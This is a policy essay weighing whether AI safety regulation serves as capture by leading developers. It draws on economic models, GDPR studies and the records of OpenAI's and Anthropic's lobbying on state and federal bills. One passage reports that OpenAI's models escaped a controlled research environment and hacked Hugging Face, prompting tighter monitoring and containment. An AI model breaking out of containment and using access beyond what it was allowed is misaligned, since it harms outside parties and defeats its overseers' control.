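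Andreessen's main precedent is the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He says the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. To show that the law helped them grow, he would have to compare small banks under the law with small banks free of it. In a podcast interview in the summer of 2023, he said big companies wanted a market that nobody could enter without "fleets of lawyers". A spokesperson for his firm declined to say which companies he meant, according to Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*.

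Bill Gurley of the venture firm Benchmark, which invested in Uber, gave a talk on the same theme that September. Mollman (2023), in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, describes him asking the audience to shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" and quoting Stigler's most famous line. Benchmark had backed Tropos Networks, whose wireless equipment many mayors hoped to use for free downtown internet. Gurley said that Verizon and Comcast had lobbyists push bills through the Pennsylvania legislature to protect themselves from such challengers, and that similar rules soon spread to other states. His account comes from an investor on the losing side, but it describes deliberate action by companies followed by a law in their favour, which Carpenter and Moss require and most AI examples lack.

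Gurley had less evidence for his claim about AI. He accused the leading companies of disparaging open source because they knew it was their biggest threat. A remark quoted by Mollman gives this some support. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in March 2023 that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition for keeping models closed. But Sutskever was explaining why OpenAI no longer published its own models, not asking the government to stop other developers from publishing theirs. Sam Altman had also told the Senate that he did not want to slow open-source efforts.

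Gurley closed by crediting Silicon Valley's success to its distance from Washington. The entrepreneur Steve Blank (2023), in *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong*, thought this was poor advice for startups entering a regulated market.

A year later, Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz turned the argument into a political programme in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024). They describe a cycle in which startups become powerful and then try to "pull the rope ladder up behind them" with laws that newcomers cannot meet. They call bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, and blame it partly on startups' absence from Washington. They say their firm will therefore support politicians of either party who help startups and oppose those who do not.

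### How a company gains from a rule that costs it money

The argument requires large companies to want rules that they must also obey. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when that would be rational. In its model, a dominant company sets the market price, and many small rivals each produce until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. If a rule raises the rivals' production costs, they produce less and the market price rises. The dominant company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

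How far the price rises depends on how everyone responds. For small changes, and with the dominant company's output held fixed, it rises by

M ÷ [1 + e ÷ ((1 − s) × f)]

where M is the increase in the rivals' cost of producing one more unit, s is the dominant company's market share, e is how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price goes up, and f is how strongly the rivals' output responds to price. Suppose the dominant company has 60 percent of the market, e is 1 and f is 2. A rule that adds $9 to the rivals' cost of serving each customer would then raise the price by $4. If the same rule costs the dominant company $1 per customer, it comes out $3 ahead on each one. If customers are four times as ready to go without the product, the price rises by only $1.50 and the gain shrinks to 50 cents.

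Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was a more credible strategy than selling below cost to ruin a competitor, because it can work without the company first losing money or the rivals closing. They list product standards and other government regulations among the ways to raise those costs. They write that a mandatory standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the company that backs it.

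*Raising rivals fixed costs* explains that the model concerns variable costs, which grow with each customer. An annual AI safety audit is a fixed cost, so a startup that survives it has no new reason to raise its price or turn customers away. The audit therefore helps the market leader only if it drives startups out or discourages people from founding them. Salop and Scheffman allow for both, but a critic of audits has to show that at least one is likely.

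A gain for the dominant company also does not prove a loss for the public. Customers usually lose when costs and prices go up, but Salop and Scheffman note that customers can benefit overall if the same change makes the product more valuable to them. A test that made hospitals willing to trust an AI model could have that effect. Salop and Scheffman's economic model leaves out people who neither buy nor sell the product, and they would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

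### A $2 million rule, with and without an exemption

Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $2 million a year. The table shows that cost as a share of annual revenue, first with no exemption and then with one for developers with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | No exemption | Exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 0 |
| $100 million | 2% | 0 |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
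| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

With the exemption, no developer pays more than 0.4 percent, so the rule's direct cost no longer gives the giant much protection. The rule could still hurt startups indirectly.

Investors back a startup in the hope that it will become very large, so a compliance cost that begins at $500 million in revenue could in theory put them off. If the cost is $2 million a year, the effect is tiny, because a startup with a 5 percent chance of ever passing the threshold has an expected cost of $100,000 a year, most of it years away. A rule costing $50 million a year would take a tenth of the revenue of a company that had just passed the threshold, and its owners might prefer to sell to a larger company. Legislators could reduce this problem by phasing the duties in.

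Customers are harder for a legislature to control. A bank that buys AI software may insist that a small supplier pass the same audit as a large one, because the bank will take the blame if something goes wrong. The startup must then spend the $2 million or lose the contract, even though the law does not require it to be audited. Something similar happened under European privacy law. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) observe in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that the big platforms' compliance decisions affected the legal liabilities of the small companies that depended on them. Many platforms announced those decisions only around the day the law took effect.

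Limits on open-weight models could cost a startup as much as the audit it is exempt from. Suppose the $10 million company spends $1 million a year running a model it downloaded for free. A new rule leads the model's developer to stop publishing, and the cheapest good substitute is a leading company's service at $3 million a year. The startup would pay $2 million more a year, which is what the audit would have cost. Salop and Scheffman's economic model fits this case better than it fits the audit, because the startup's fees would grow with every customer it served.

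The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that open source lowers barriers to competition. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the technology adviser Eric Miller predicts that suppressing open models would force business users to buy from companies such as Anthropic. The damage would be gradual, since copies already downloaded would keep working while they fell behind newer models. It would also depend on how the rule was written, because a duty to test a model before publishing it is a much smaller burden than a ban.

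### What European privacy law did to small companies

The best evidence that regulation can reduce the number of small technology companies comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It gave people rights over their personal data, such as the right to have it erased, and required companies to get consent for many uses of it. Violations carry fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's annual revenue, whichever is larger.

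Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2 percent. The disappearances probably mattered little to users, since developers have the least reason to keep unpopular apps. The fall in new releases mattered more, because the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall, so the law kept out good ideas as well as bad ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run users lose 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps beyond what they pay. The estimate excludes the value of better privacy. Apps did become less intrusive, although this partly continued an earlier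 trend.

The study's main weakness is the lack of a comparison group. The GDPR covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is, so few apps were unaffected. Something else that happened in 2018 could explain part of the drop. A change in Google's own policies is an unlikely explanation, though, because new arrivals in Apple's store also fell by about half, from roughly 200,000 a quarter. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These figures may be too low, because developers who had gone out of business could not answer.

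*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that after the regulation took effect in May 2018, the number of deals and the money raised by European technology ventures fell relative to ventures in the United States and elsewhere. The effect was strongest for companies that were newer, relied on data or sold to consumers. A 2025 study by Jia and colleagues used deals from 2014 to 2019 to see which investors had pulled back. Relative to deals in American ventures, European deals led by American investors fell by 20.63 percent in number and 13.15 percent in value. Those led by European investors fell by 12.98 and 4.50 percent, but neither decline was statistically significant. Distance probably made it harder for American investors to judge whether a startup complied with the law. They more often joined deals led by a European investor,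 and the likelihood of a joint deal rose by about 37 percent.

These percentages may overstate Europe's loss. If an American investor moves $1 million from a startup in Berlin to one in Boston, the gap between the two cities widens by $2 million, although Berlin has lost only $1 million.

None of this shows that the largest companies gained. Reason's *Study*, an article in the libertarian magazine about the app research, notes that critics had warned the GDPR would entrench the largest companies. Testing this requires looking at market shares. Janßen and colleagues mention two studies of concentration among web technology services, the outside tools that websites build into their pages. Both found that websites used fewer outside suppliers after the law took effect but that the reduction was temporary, which makes them weak evidence for lasting entrenchment.

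The privacy research is a poor guide to rules that apply only to frontier developers. The GDPR applied to companies of every size, including people who made a single app. For a developer that spends $1 billion to train a model, a $2 million compliance cost would add only 0.2 percent. The GDPR also reduced what companies could earn, whereas a safety test does not reduce the revenue from each sale. More than two thirds of app revenue came from advertising, and 38 percent of the surveyed developers who relied on it said their revenue had fallen.

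The research is more relevant to broad AI laws that bind everyone who makes or uses, say, hiring software. Jia and colleagues attribute part of the GDPR's cost to uncertainty about what counted as compliance, and an AI law that demands "reasonable" precautions could create the same uncertainty. The finding about unpredictable success may apply even at the frontier. If nobody can tell which line of AI research will succeed, as Goldstein and Salib believe, losing a few small developers could do more harm than their present size suggests.

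Direct evidence on AI laws is thinner. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025), a free-market research group, told the White House that states had enacted or were considering about 1,000 AI bills and that the burden of complying had serious consequences for American innovators. The count is a poor measure of that burden because it combines laws already in force with bills that may never pass. As evidence of the burden, the institute cites *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, which Will Rinehart published with the American Enterprise Institute in September 2025, but it repeats no dollar figure. A cost estimate would support the argument about startups only if it separated fixed costs from costs that grow with a company's size and showed who pays them.

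### Where investors and libertarians differ

Venture capitalists have money at stake in this argument, as Mollman points out. Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, reports that Andreessen's firm had put nearly $50 million into political action committees in about half a year, most of it into Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main political fund. Parts of the agenda, such as its opposition to a tax on unrealised capital gains and its complaint that regulators block large companies from buying startups, serve investors at least as much as competition. When a large company buys a startup, the investors get paid and the market loses a possible competitor. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, one of the largest technology companies and then a leading publisher of open models, so a policy of no restrictions on open source suited Meta as well as the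 startups.

Investors do not all have the same interests in this debate. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, owns a stake in Anthropic and says he is proud of it. But in September 2026 he called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing "very dangerous" and warned of an oligopoly controlling AI policy, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). Rules that protected Anthropic would make his stake more valuable, so he was speaking against at least one of his own interests. His firm, 8VC, also has investments in other technology companies.

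Libertarian groups oppose, on principle, making any company get the state's permission to build something, whether it is Google or a startup. This often leads them to the same position as the investors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants competition agencies to review their 2023 merger guidelines, which it says discourage the acquisitions that help startups raise capital. The critics it cites include Ted Bolema, who wrote on the guidelines for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre.

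The two groups are further apart on government help. In 2023 Andreessen wrote that the government should neither obstruct nor assist AI startups. By 2024 he and Horowitz were asking for policies to rebuild American manufacturing around AI and for a "whole-of-government program" to help American technology companies succeed abroad. The Competitive Enterprise Institute approvingly quotes a lawyer who contrasts America's reliance on private capital with China's state industrial policy. Stigler's followers have reason to be wary of government help, since money was the first item on his list of what industries seek from the state.

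Some libertarians are also more open to new rules than Andreessen is. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* accuses Dario Amodei of seeking protection from competitors. But it also quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who calls national transparency regulation "absolutely the way to go". He objected to 50 different state versions, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute likewise wants federal law to override the states. The institute also wants new guidance on when competitors may work together, particularly on AI safety and security. That guidance would have to avoid permitting the cartel that Andreessen fears.

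### The exchange of August 2026

In August 2026 Amodei answered the capture charge himself. The investor Gavin Baker had said on *All-In*, a podcast that David Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had told him Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker took this to mean that Anthropic and the government alone would decide who could use powerful AI. Sacks repeated his view that Amodei was using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Anthropic's head of communications called the quotation attributed to Amodei "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Sacks noted that Amodei had not personally addressed Baker's account.

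In a post on X, Amodei rejected what he called a "false choice" between using regulation to concentrate AI in a few hands and distributing it widely. He argued that the effect of regulation depends on what the rules contain, and that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do. He said Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the leading developers and helped their challengers. California's SB 53, which it supported, had a $500 million threshold. The federal tests it favoured were more rigorous for frontier models than for others. Its preferred version of *Pacing the Frontier* would hold back only the very best models while everyone else caught up. Amodei also argued that AI concentrates power even without regulation, because it rewards scale, and that open weights partly shift that power to whoever owns the most chips.

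Sacks replied that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long queues. He wrote that models would have to wait for approval while China imposed no such delay on itself. Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, but Sacks sees its power as a reason not to centralise it.

Amodei's answer works well against the claim about fixed costs, for the reasons in the table above, but delay is a separate problem. A startup with twelve months of cash would lose a quarter of that time to a three-month approval process, while a leading company could keep selling its previous model. A system that tests only frontier models would spare the startup until it caught up, then delay it just as it began to threaten the leaders. But the leaders would have to wait first. If they had to wait three months to release each new model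 and a follower six months behind did not, the follower's lag would shrink to three months.

Kahn sided with Amodei and pointed to San Francisco, where more than 3,000 restaurants compete despite many rules. He conceded that big chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison makes AI regulation look a little better than it should, because no test for a safe frontier model is as settled as the standards for a clean kitchen. Whoever wrote the test would have a lot of discretion, and companies would try to influence it. Amodei's post also endorsed Demis Hassabis's idea for a body like FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Critics of capture have more reason to worry about that proposal than about a revenue threshold, because the largest developers would supply much of the expertise.

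### Regulating uses instead of development

Andreessen's alternative is to let large companies, startups and open-source developers all build AI as fast as they can, with no licences and no regulatory barriers to open source. Police and prosecutors would enforce the laws that already forbid hacking, theft, terrorism and making bioweapons, and legislators would ban any new harmful uses that emerged. Governments would work with companies to use AI to defend against such crimes.

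This approach helps small companies because a law against fraud costs an honest startup almost nothing and applies to a giant in the same way. It also suits harms that a person commits with a finished product, if the damage is limited enough for a trial to follow. Punishment afterwards is little use against a pandemic. Andreessen can accept that gap because he thinks the larger danger is imaginary. He wrote in 2023 that AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

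An incident in July 2026 did not fit this scheme. Kahn reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer had misused a product, so there was no use to ban, and the models did this without being alive. Hacking was already a crime, as Andreessen says, but criminal law requires a person who meant to commit it. OpenAI responded by changing how it develops AI. It paused parts of its training for two weeks, monitored its models more closely and made it harder for them to reach the internet from test environments. An opponent of licensing can point out that no regulator ordered these changes, but OpenAI made them only after its models had broken into another company's systems.

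## What AI companies have lobbied for

OpenAI chose to change its training after the Hugging Face break-in, and it could reverse that change. The requirements that a company asks legislators to impose on it, or to leave out, are better evidence about the capture charge.

The venture and libertarian version of the charge predicts that the leading developers will campaign for licences, audits or approvals that apply to everyone, and oppose exemptions for small developers. The progressive version predicts that they will warn publicly about catastrophe, accept light duties related to it, and try to weaken any rule that would burden them heavily now.

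Support for a light rule is weak evidence of a company's motives, because a cynical company and a worried one could both support it at little expense. A strict rule for all developers is a better way to distinguish the two versions of the charge, since leading companies should support it if the libertarian version is right and oppose it if the progressive version is right. A strict rule that exempts small developers is the best test of sincerity, because it costs the leading companies money without protecting them from startups.

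### OpenAI and the European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In 2022 European legislators were considering treating general-purpose systems as high-risk too, because customers can use them for almost anything. That September, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page white paper opposing the idea. Perrigo (2023) made the document public the following June in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

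OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," in a passage quoted in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023). Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI Lobbied For Weaker AI Regulations* reports that the company also wanted its image generator DALL-E left out of the high-risk category, which carries duties such as traceability, transparency and human oversight. Microsoft and Google had already argued that these duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use rather than those that build the general system.

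That division of duties favours large developers. Suppose a startup with 12 employees builds a hiring tool on GPT-3. Under OpenAI's proposal, the startup would have to document the tool's risks without having seen OpenAI's training data. OpenAI had a reasonable point, since a developer cannot foresee every use of a general system. But exempting the large developer would have moved costs from it to smaller companies, and the libertarian argument about compliance costs does not account for this kind of exemption.

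The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it gave makers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts* concludes from this that the lobbying succeeded. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is a well-documented candidate for corrosive capture, because the white paper shows deliberate action and the text then changed in the direction OpenAI wanted. OpenAI's influence is harder to establish, since two much larger companies wanted the same thing. The final Act of 2024 also imposed duties on every maker of general-purpose models, and extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

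Perrigo contrasted the lobbying with OpenAI's public calls for stronger rules. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments and that the Act had changed a great deal since then, in a statement reproduced in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*. The white paper came eight months before Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, so he could have changed his mind in between. But within two years he had abandoned that request, which did the most to start the capture charge. When Ted Cruz asked him at a Senate hearing in May 2025 about a European-style system of prior approval, Altman answered that it would be "disastrous".

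### Three state bills

California's SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, was the first serious American attempt to regulate frontier models for catastrophic risk. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and expensive modifications of them. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

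Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law a year later and relies mainly on disclosure. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. A violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. The law doesn't require audits or give the state power to block a model.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that dropped this ban and brought most of the law into line with SB 53.

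| Bill | Who it covered | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Meta | Andreessen Horowitz and startups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Models costing over $100 million to train | Opposed | Asked for amendments, then gave cautious support | Both opposed | The firm opposed, as did more than 100 startups in a letter from Y Combinator |
| SB 53 (signed 2025) | Mainly developers with revenue over $500 million | Asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements instead | Endorsed | Meta lobbied against it, then called it a positive step; a trade group that Google helps fund opposed it | The firm opposed |
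| RAISE (signed 2025) | First by computing cost, then by revenue over $500 million | Supported the signed version | Had doubts about the first version, supported the signed one | An alliance that includes Meta advertised against it | The firm opposed |

The fight over SB 1047 is the clearest evidence against the libertarian version. Investors who opposed the bill said it would protect the big AI companies, but those companies opposed it too. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that such matters should be left to the federal government. Google and Meta also sent letters of opposition.

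Andreessen's supporters could reply that SB 1047's $100 million threshold spared nearly all startups, so the bill offered big companies little protection from competition. Those companies' opposition to it therefore does not show how they would respond to a rule that offered more. This reply is fair, but it is inconsistent with calling the bill a barrier to startups. The remaining complaint from Andreessen's firm concerned open-weight models, whose developers feared liability for copies that other people had altered.

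Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, granted that SB 53 had thoughtful provisions for startups but warned that it could squeeze them out and entrench the biggest companies. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made a similar argument in June 2025, when he said that fines under the RAISE Act could endanger smaller companies, although the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing.

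### Anthropic's part in the state bills

Both sides of the argument over industry capture can cite Anthropic's letters on California's SB 1047. In July 2024 the company asked for amendments that would remove a proposed new regulator and sharply limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted many of these changes, which weakened a strict bill. In August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. No other leading developer wrote in favour of the bill.

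Amodei gave his own explanation in a long post on X in December 2026, which the Chinese news report *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (凤凰网, 2026) translated in full. He had concluded early on that the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and that all of them hated it far more than ordinary legislation. He spent weeks reading the text, drafted several alternative structures and tried to persuade the other companies, but they found even the amended bill too strict. He wrote that one investor made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose it outright.

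He also read public choice theory, the branch of economics to which Stigler's article belongs, to see whether the capture charge held up. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that critics apply the idea to AI in ways that make little sense. He was an interested party and wrote this account two years later to answer critics in the AI safety movement, but the other companies' letters support what he wrote about their hostility.

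According to Amodei, Anthropic worked on a stronger draft of SB 53, and the bill's author then made concessions until at least one other large developer was willing to be neutral. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for whistleblower protection. The final text mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a faked safety test may not qualify.

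If Amodei is right about the bargaining, California's law was shaped partly by what the most reluctant large developers would accept. This influence is closer to Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture than anything in the executives' speeches, and it removed duties.

### What 17 policy experts told Wei and colleagues

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about what capture would look like in the United States, which companies were exerting influence and how. The experts worried mainly about three outcomes: no regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. The first two are corrosive capture. The third resembles the progressive complaint that rules about extinction crowd out rules about discrimination.

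Wei and colleagues counted how many of the interviews brought up each channel of influence:

- agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers take up, in 15;
- advocacy, such as lobbying, in 13;
- academic capture, such as funding that makes researchers dependent, in 10;
- information management, or control over what officials learn, in 9;
- the high status of the industry's experts in officials' eyes, in 7;
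- influence over the media, also in 7.

These counts reflect what the experts had noticed or suspected, not how often a channel changed a rule. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, and a group with more venture investors, for example, might have worried more about barriers to entry. The study is best read as a list of hypotheses from well-placed observers. The SB 1047 letters fit the second item, but agenda-setting, the most commonly mentioned channel, is among the hardest to check because it leaves fewer documents.

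### Mandatory testing in 2026

Until 2026, the companies' support for regulation was strongest on disclosure, which adds little work for a developer that already publishes safety reports. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough and proposed rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results were bad enough. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorised, inspected and held to standards.

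This request went well beyond SB 53. Anthropic would have been among the first companies to need a test, and failing it could have stopped a product that had cost billions of dollars. The computing threshold would have exempted small developers. Neither version of the charge predicts such a request.

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, took a similar direction. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It would require outside evaluators who meet set standards to assess developers' models and safety practices for catastrophic risk. In September OpenAI supported independent verification under the bill, although two years earlier it had opposed SB 1047, which included annual audits. The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on frontier AI, so the industry's support could reflect a wish for testing or for freedom from state regulation.

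A Massachusetts proposal can help tell these motives apart, because a state bill brings no such relief. It would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic broke with Google and OpenAI over the proposal. Amodei says Anthropic pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in five states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI's support for independent verification seems to depend on who requires it and on what terms.

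### The draft bill that leaked in October

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

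Suppose an evaluator hired by a developer finds that a new model could carry out a cyberattack causing $3 billion in damage. Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the evaluator must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if the risk is imminent. The department cannot order the model offline itself, but must petition a federal court and make its own detailed case. It could not use this power at all if the expected damage were $800 million. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide "without deference" to either the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

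Evaluators would register with the department but could certify themselves. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The department could not set standards for evaluators or define what made a model safe.

Anthropic's draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. States would have kept their laws on child safety and civil rights. The FRONTIER Act would displace mostly the same laws, but Anthropic's draft also aimed to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim found some of the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI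 research stronger than FRONTIER's.

The draft was weaker than Amodei's essay of four months earlier in two ways. Amodei proposed private evaluators authorised and inspected by the government, whereas the draft let evaluators certify themselves. He also took the FAA as his model, and the FAA can act before going to court, as it did when it grounded Boeing's 737 MAX by emergency order in March 2019. But the FAA had left much of that aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees. An evaluator whom the developer picks and pays would be in a similar position, and the draft gave the government less authority to supervise the work.

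### Merchant, Mowshowitz and Anthropic's reply

The draft drew accusations of industry capture from people who seldom agree. Brian Merchant, who had dismissed talk of an AI apocalypse as marketing since 2023, considered the draft an attempt by Anthropic to set its own terms. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026), he calls it "a bad joke" that would require almost nothing of the company while draining the political will for real rules. He notes that none of the summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, would have met the thresholds for government intervention, although some involved felonies.

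Merchant is right about the incidents but goes too far when he writes that the draft would let models kill dozens of people "without penalty". The thresholds applied only to the power to block a model. Victims could still have sued, and the draft left state liability law in place. The draft would also have changed federal law, which did not require any outside evaluation.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the danger of extinction very seriously, reached a similar verdict from the opposite starting point. He thinks ordinary cost-benefit analysis is wrong for irreversible mistakes, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government had already done this informally, and badly, with Anthropic's model Fable 5. He would prefer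 a formal power that a developer could quickly challenge in court. He thought the draft bill looked like a choice to put business interests first, because the lab's chosen evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the lab. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced.

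Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered within days. He said the draft put the company's published framework into legislative language at the request of congressional offices, and did not contain everything the company wanted. He agreed it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds, which came from California law. He defended the role of the courts because the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse", and said the government would keep its other national security powers. He promised to rewrite the section on state law so that states could still help set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model.

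In his December post, Amodei took responsibility for the errors. He wrote that he had not read the draft himself and that its override of state law was too broad. But he defended the principle behind the court petition. He argued that officials tend to be more rigorous when they must justify each decision to a court, and that agencies with unlimited power to block a product often become lax because nobody makes them follow a disciplined procedure.

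The Civil Aeronautics Board had wide discretion and still was not tough on the airlines, which gives some support to the first half of that argument. But it is not clear from the argument why the court had to act first. A law could let the department suspend a model for two weeks and require it to defend the suspension before a judge within that time. The dangerous model would be offline while the department made its case.

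Hashim argues instead that Anthropic was protecting itself from an erratic executive branch that had targeted it. A company can have good reason to fear arbitrary officials and still write a law that suits it too well. Anthropic's reluctance to let officials stop a model on their own authority also predates its quarrel with the government, since in 2024 it asked California to limit the state's power to act before harm occurred.

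### The five principles of November

By late November Anthropic's public position was stricter than the draft. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes federal legislation built on five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must submit to testing and auditing.
3. Evaluators must work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.
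5. Developers and governments must pace the frontier, so that the most capable models advance no faster than safety work allows.

Amodei also changed course on state law. He writes that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits, in passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that wanted regulation as a shield would be unlikely to give up protection from both stricter state laws and lawsuits.

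Anthropic had already let evaluators in voluntarily, so a law applying the third principle to every developer would raise its rivals' costs more than its own. This is Salop and Scheffman's strategy applied against other large developers instead of startups. The fourth and fifth principles would constrain Anthropic more than its rivals if it is in the lead, because a limit on the pace of development most restricts the company closest to reaching it. Pacing might also require a waiver from competition law, and such a waiver is itself disputed.

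*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposal got a chilly reception from the rest of the industry. Competitors' dislike could mean that the proposal is sincere, or only that it would hurt them.

### How the record fits each version

Most of the largest developers have behaved as the progressive version predicts. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI and Google had earlier worked to keep general-purpose models out of Europe's high-risk category. OpenAI and Meta became more favorable to SB 53 and RAISE only after legislators had reduced them to disclosure requirements or the governor had signed them. But the companies split in 2025 over the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed and Meta refused to sign.

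There is much less evidence for the libertarian version. The strongest is still Altman's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency, though he also asked for a threshold that would spare startups. None of the three state bills provides an example of a leading developer fighting to extend a costly duty to small competitors. The libertarian version could still prove right if Congress passes a testing law and the largest developers shape the tests, because a newcomer with a different design might then struggle to pass them.

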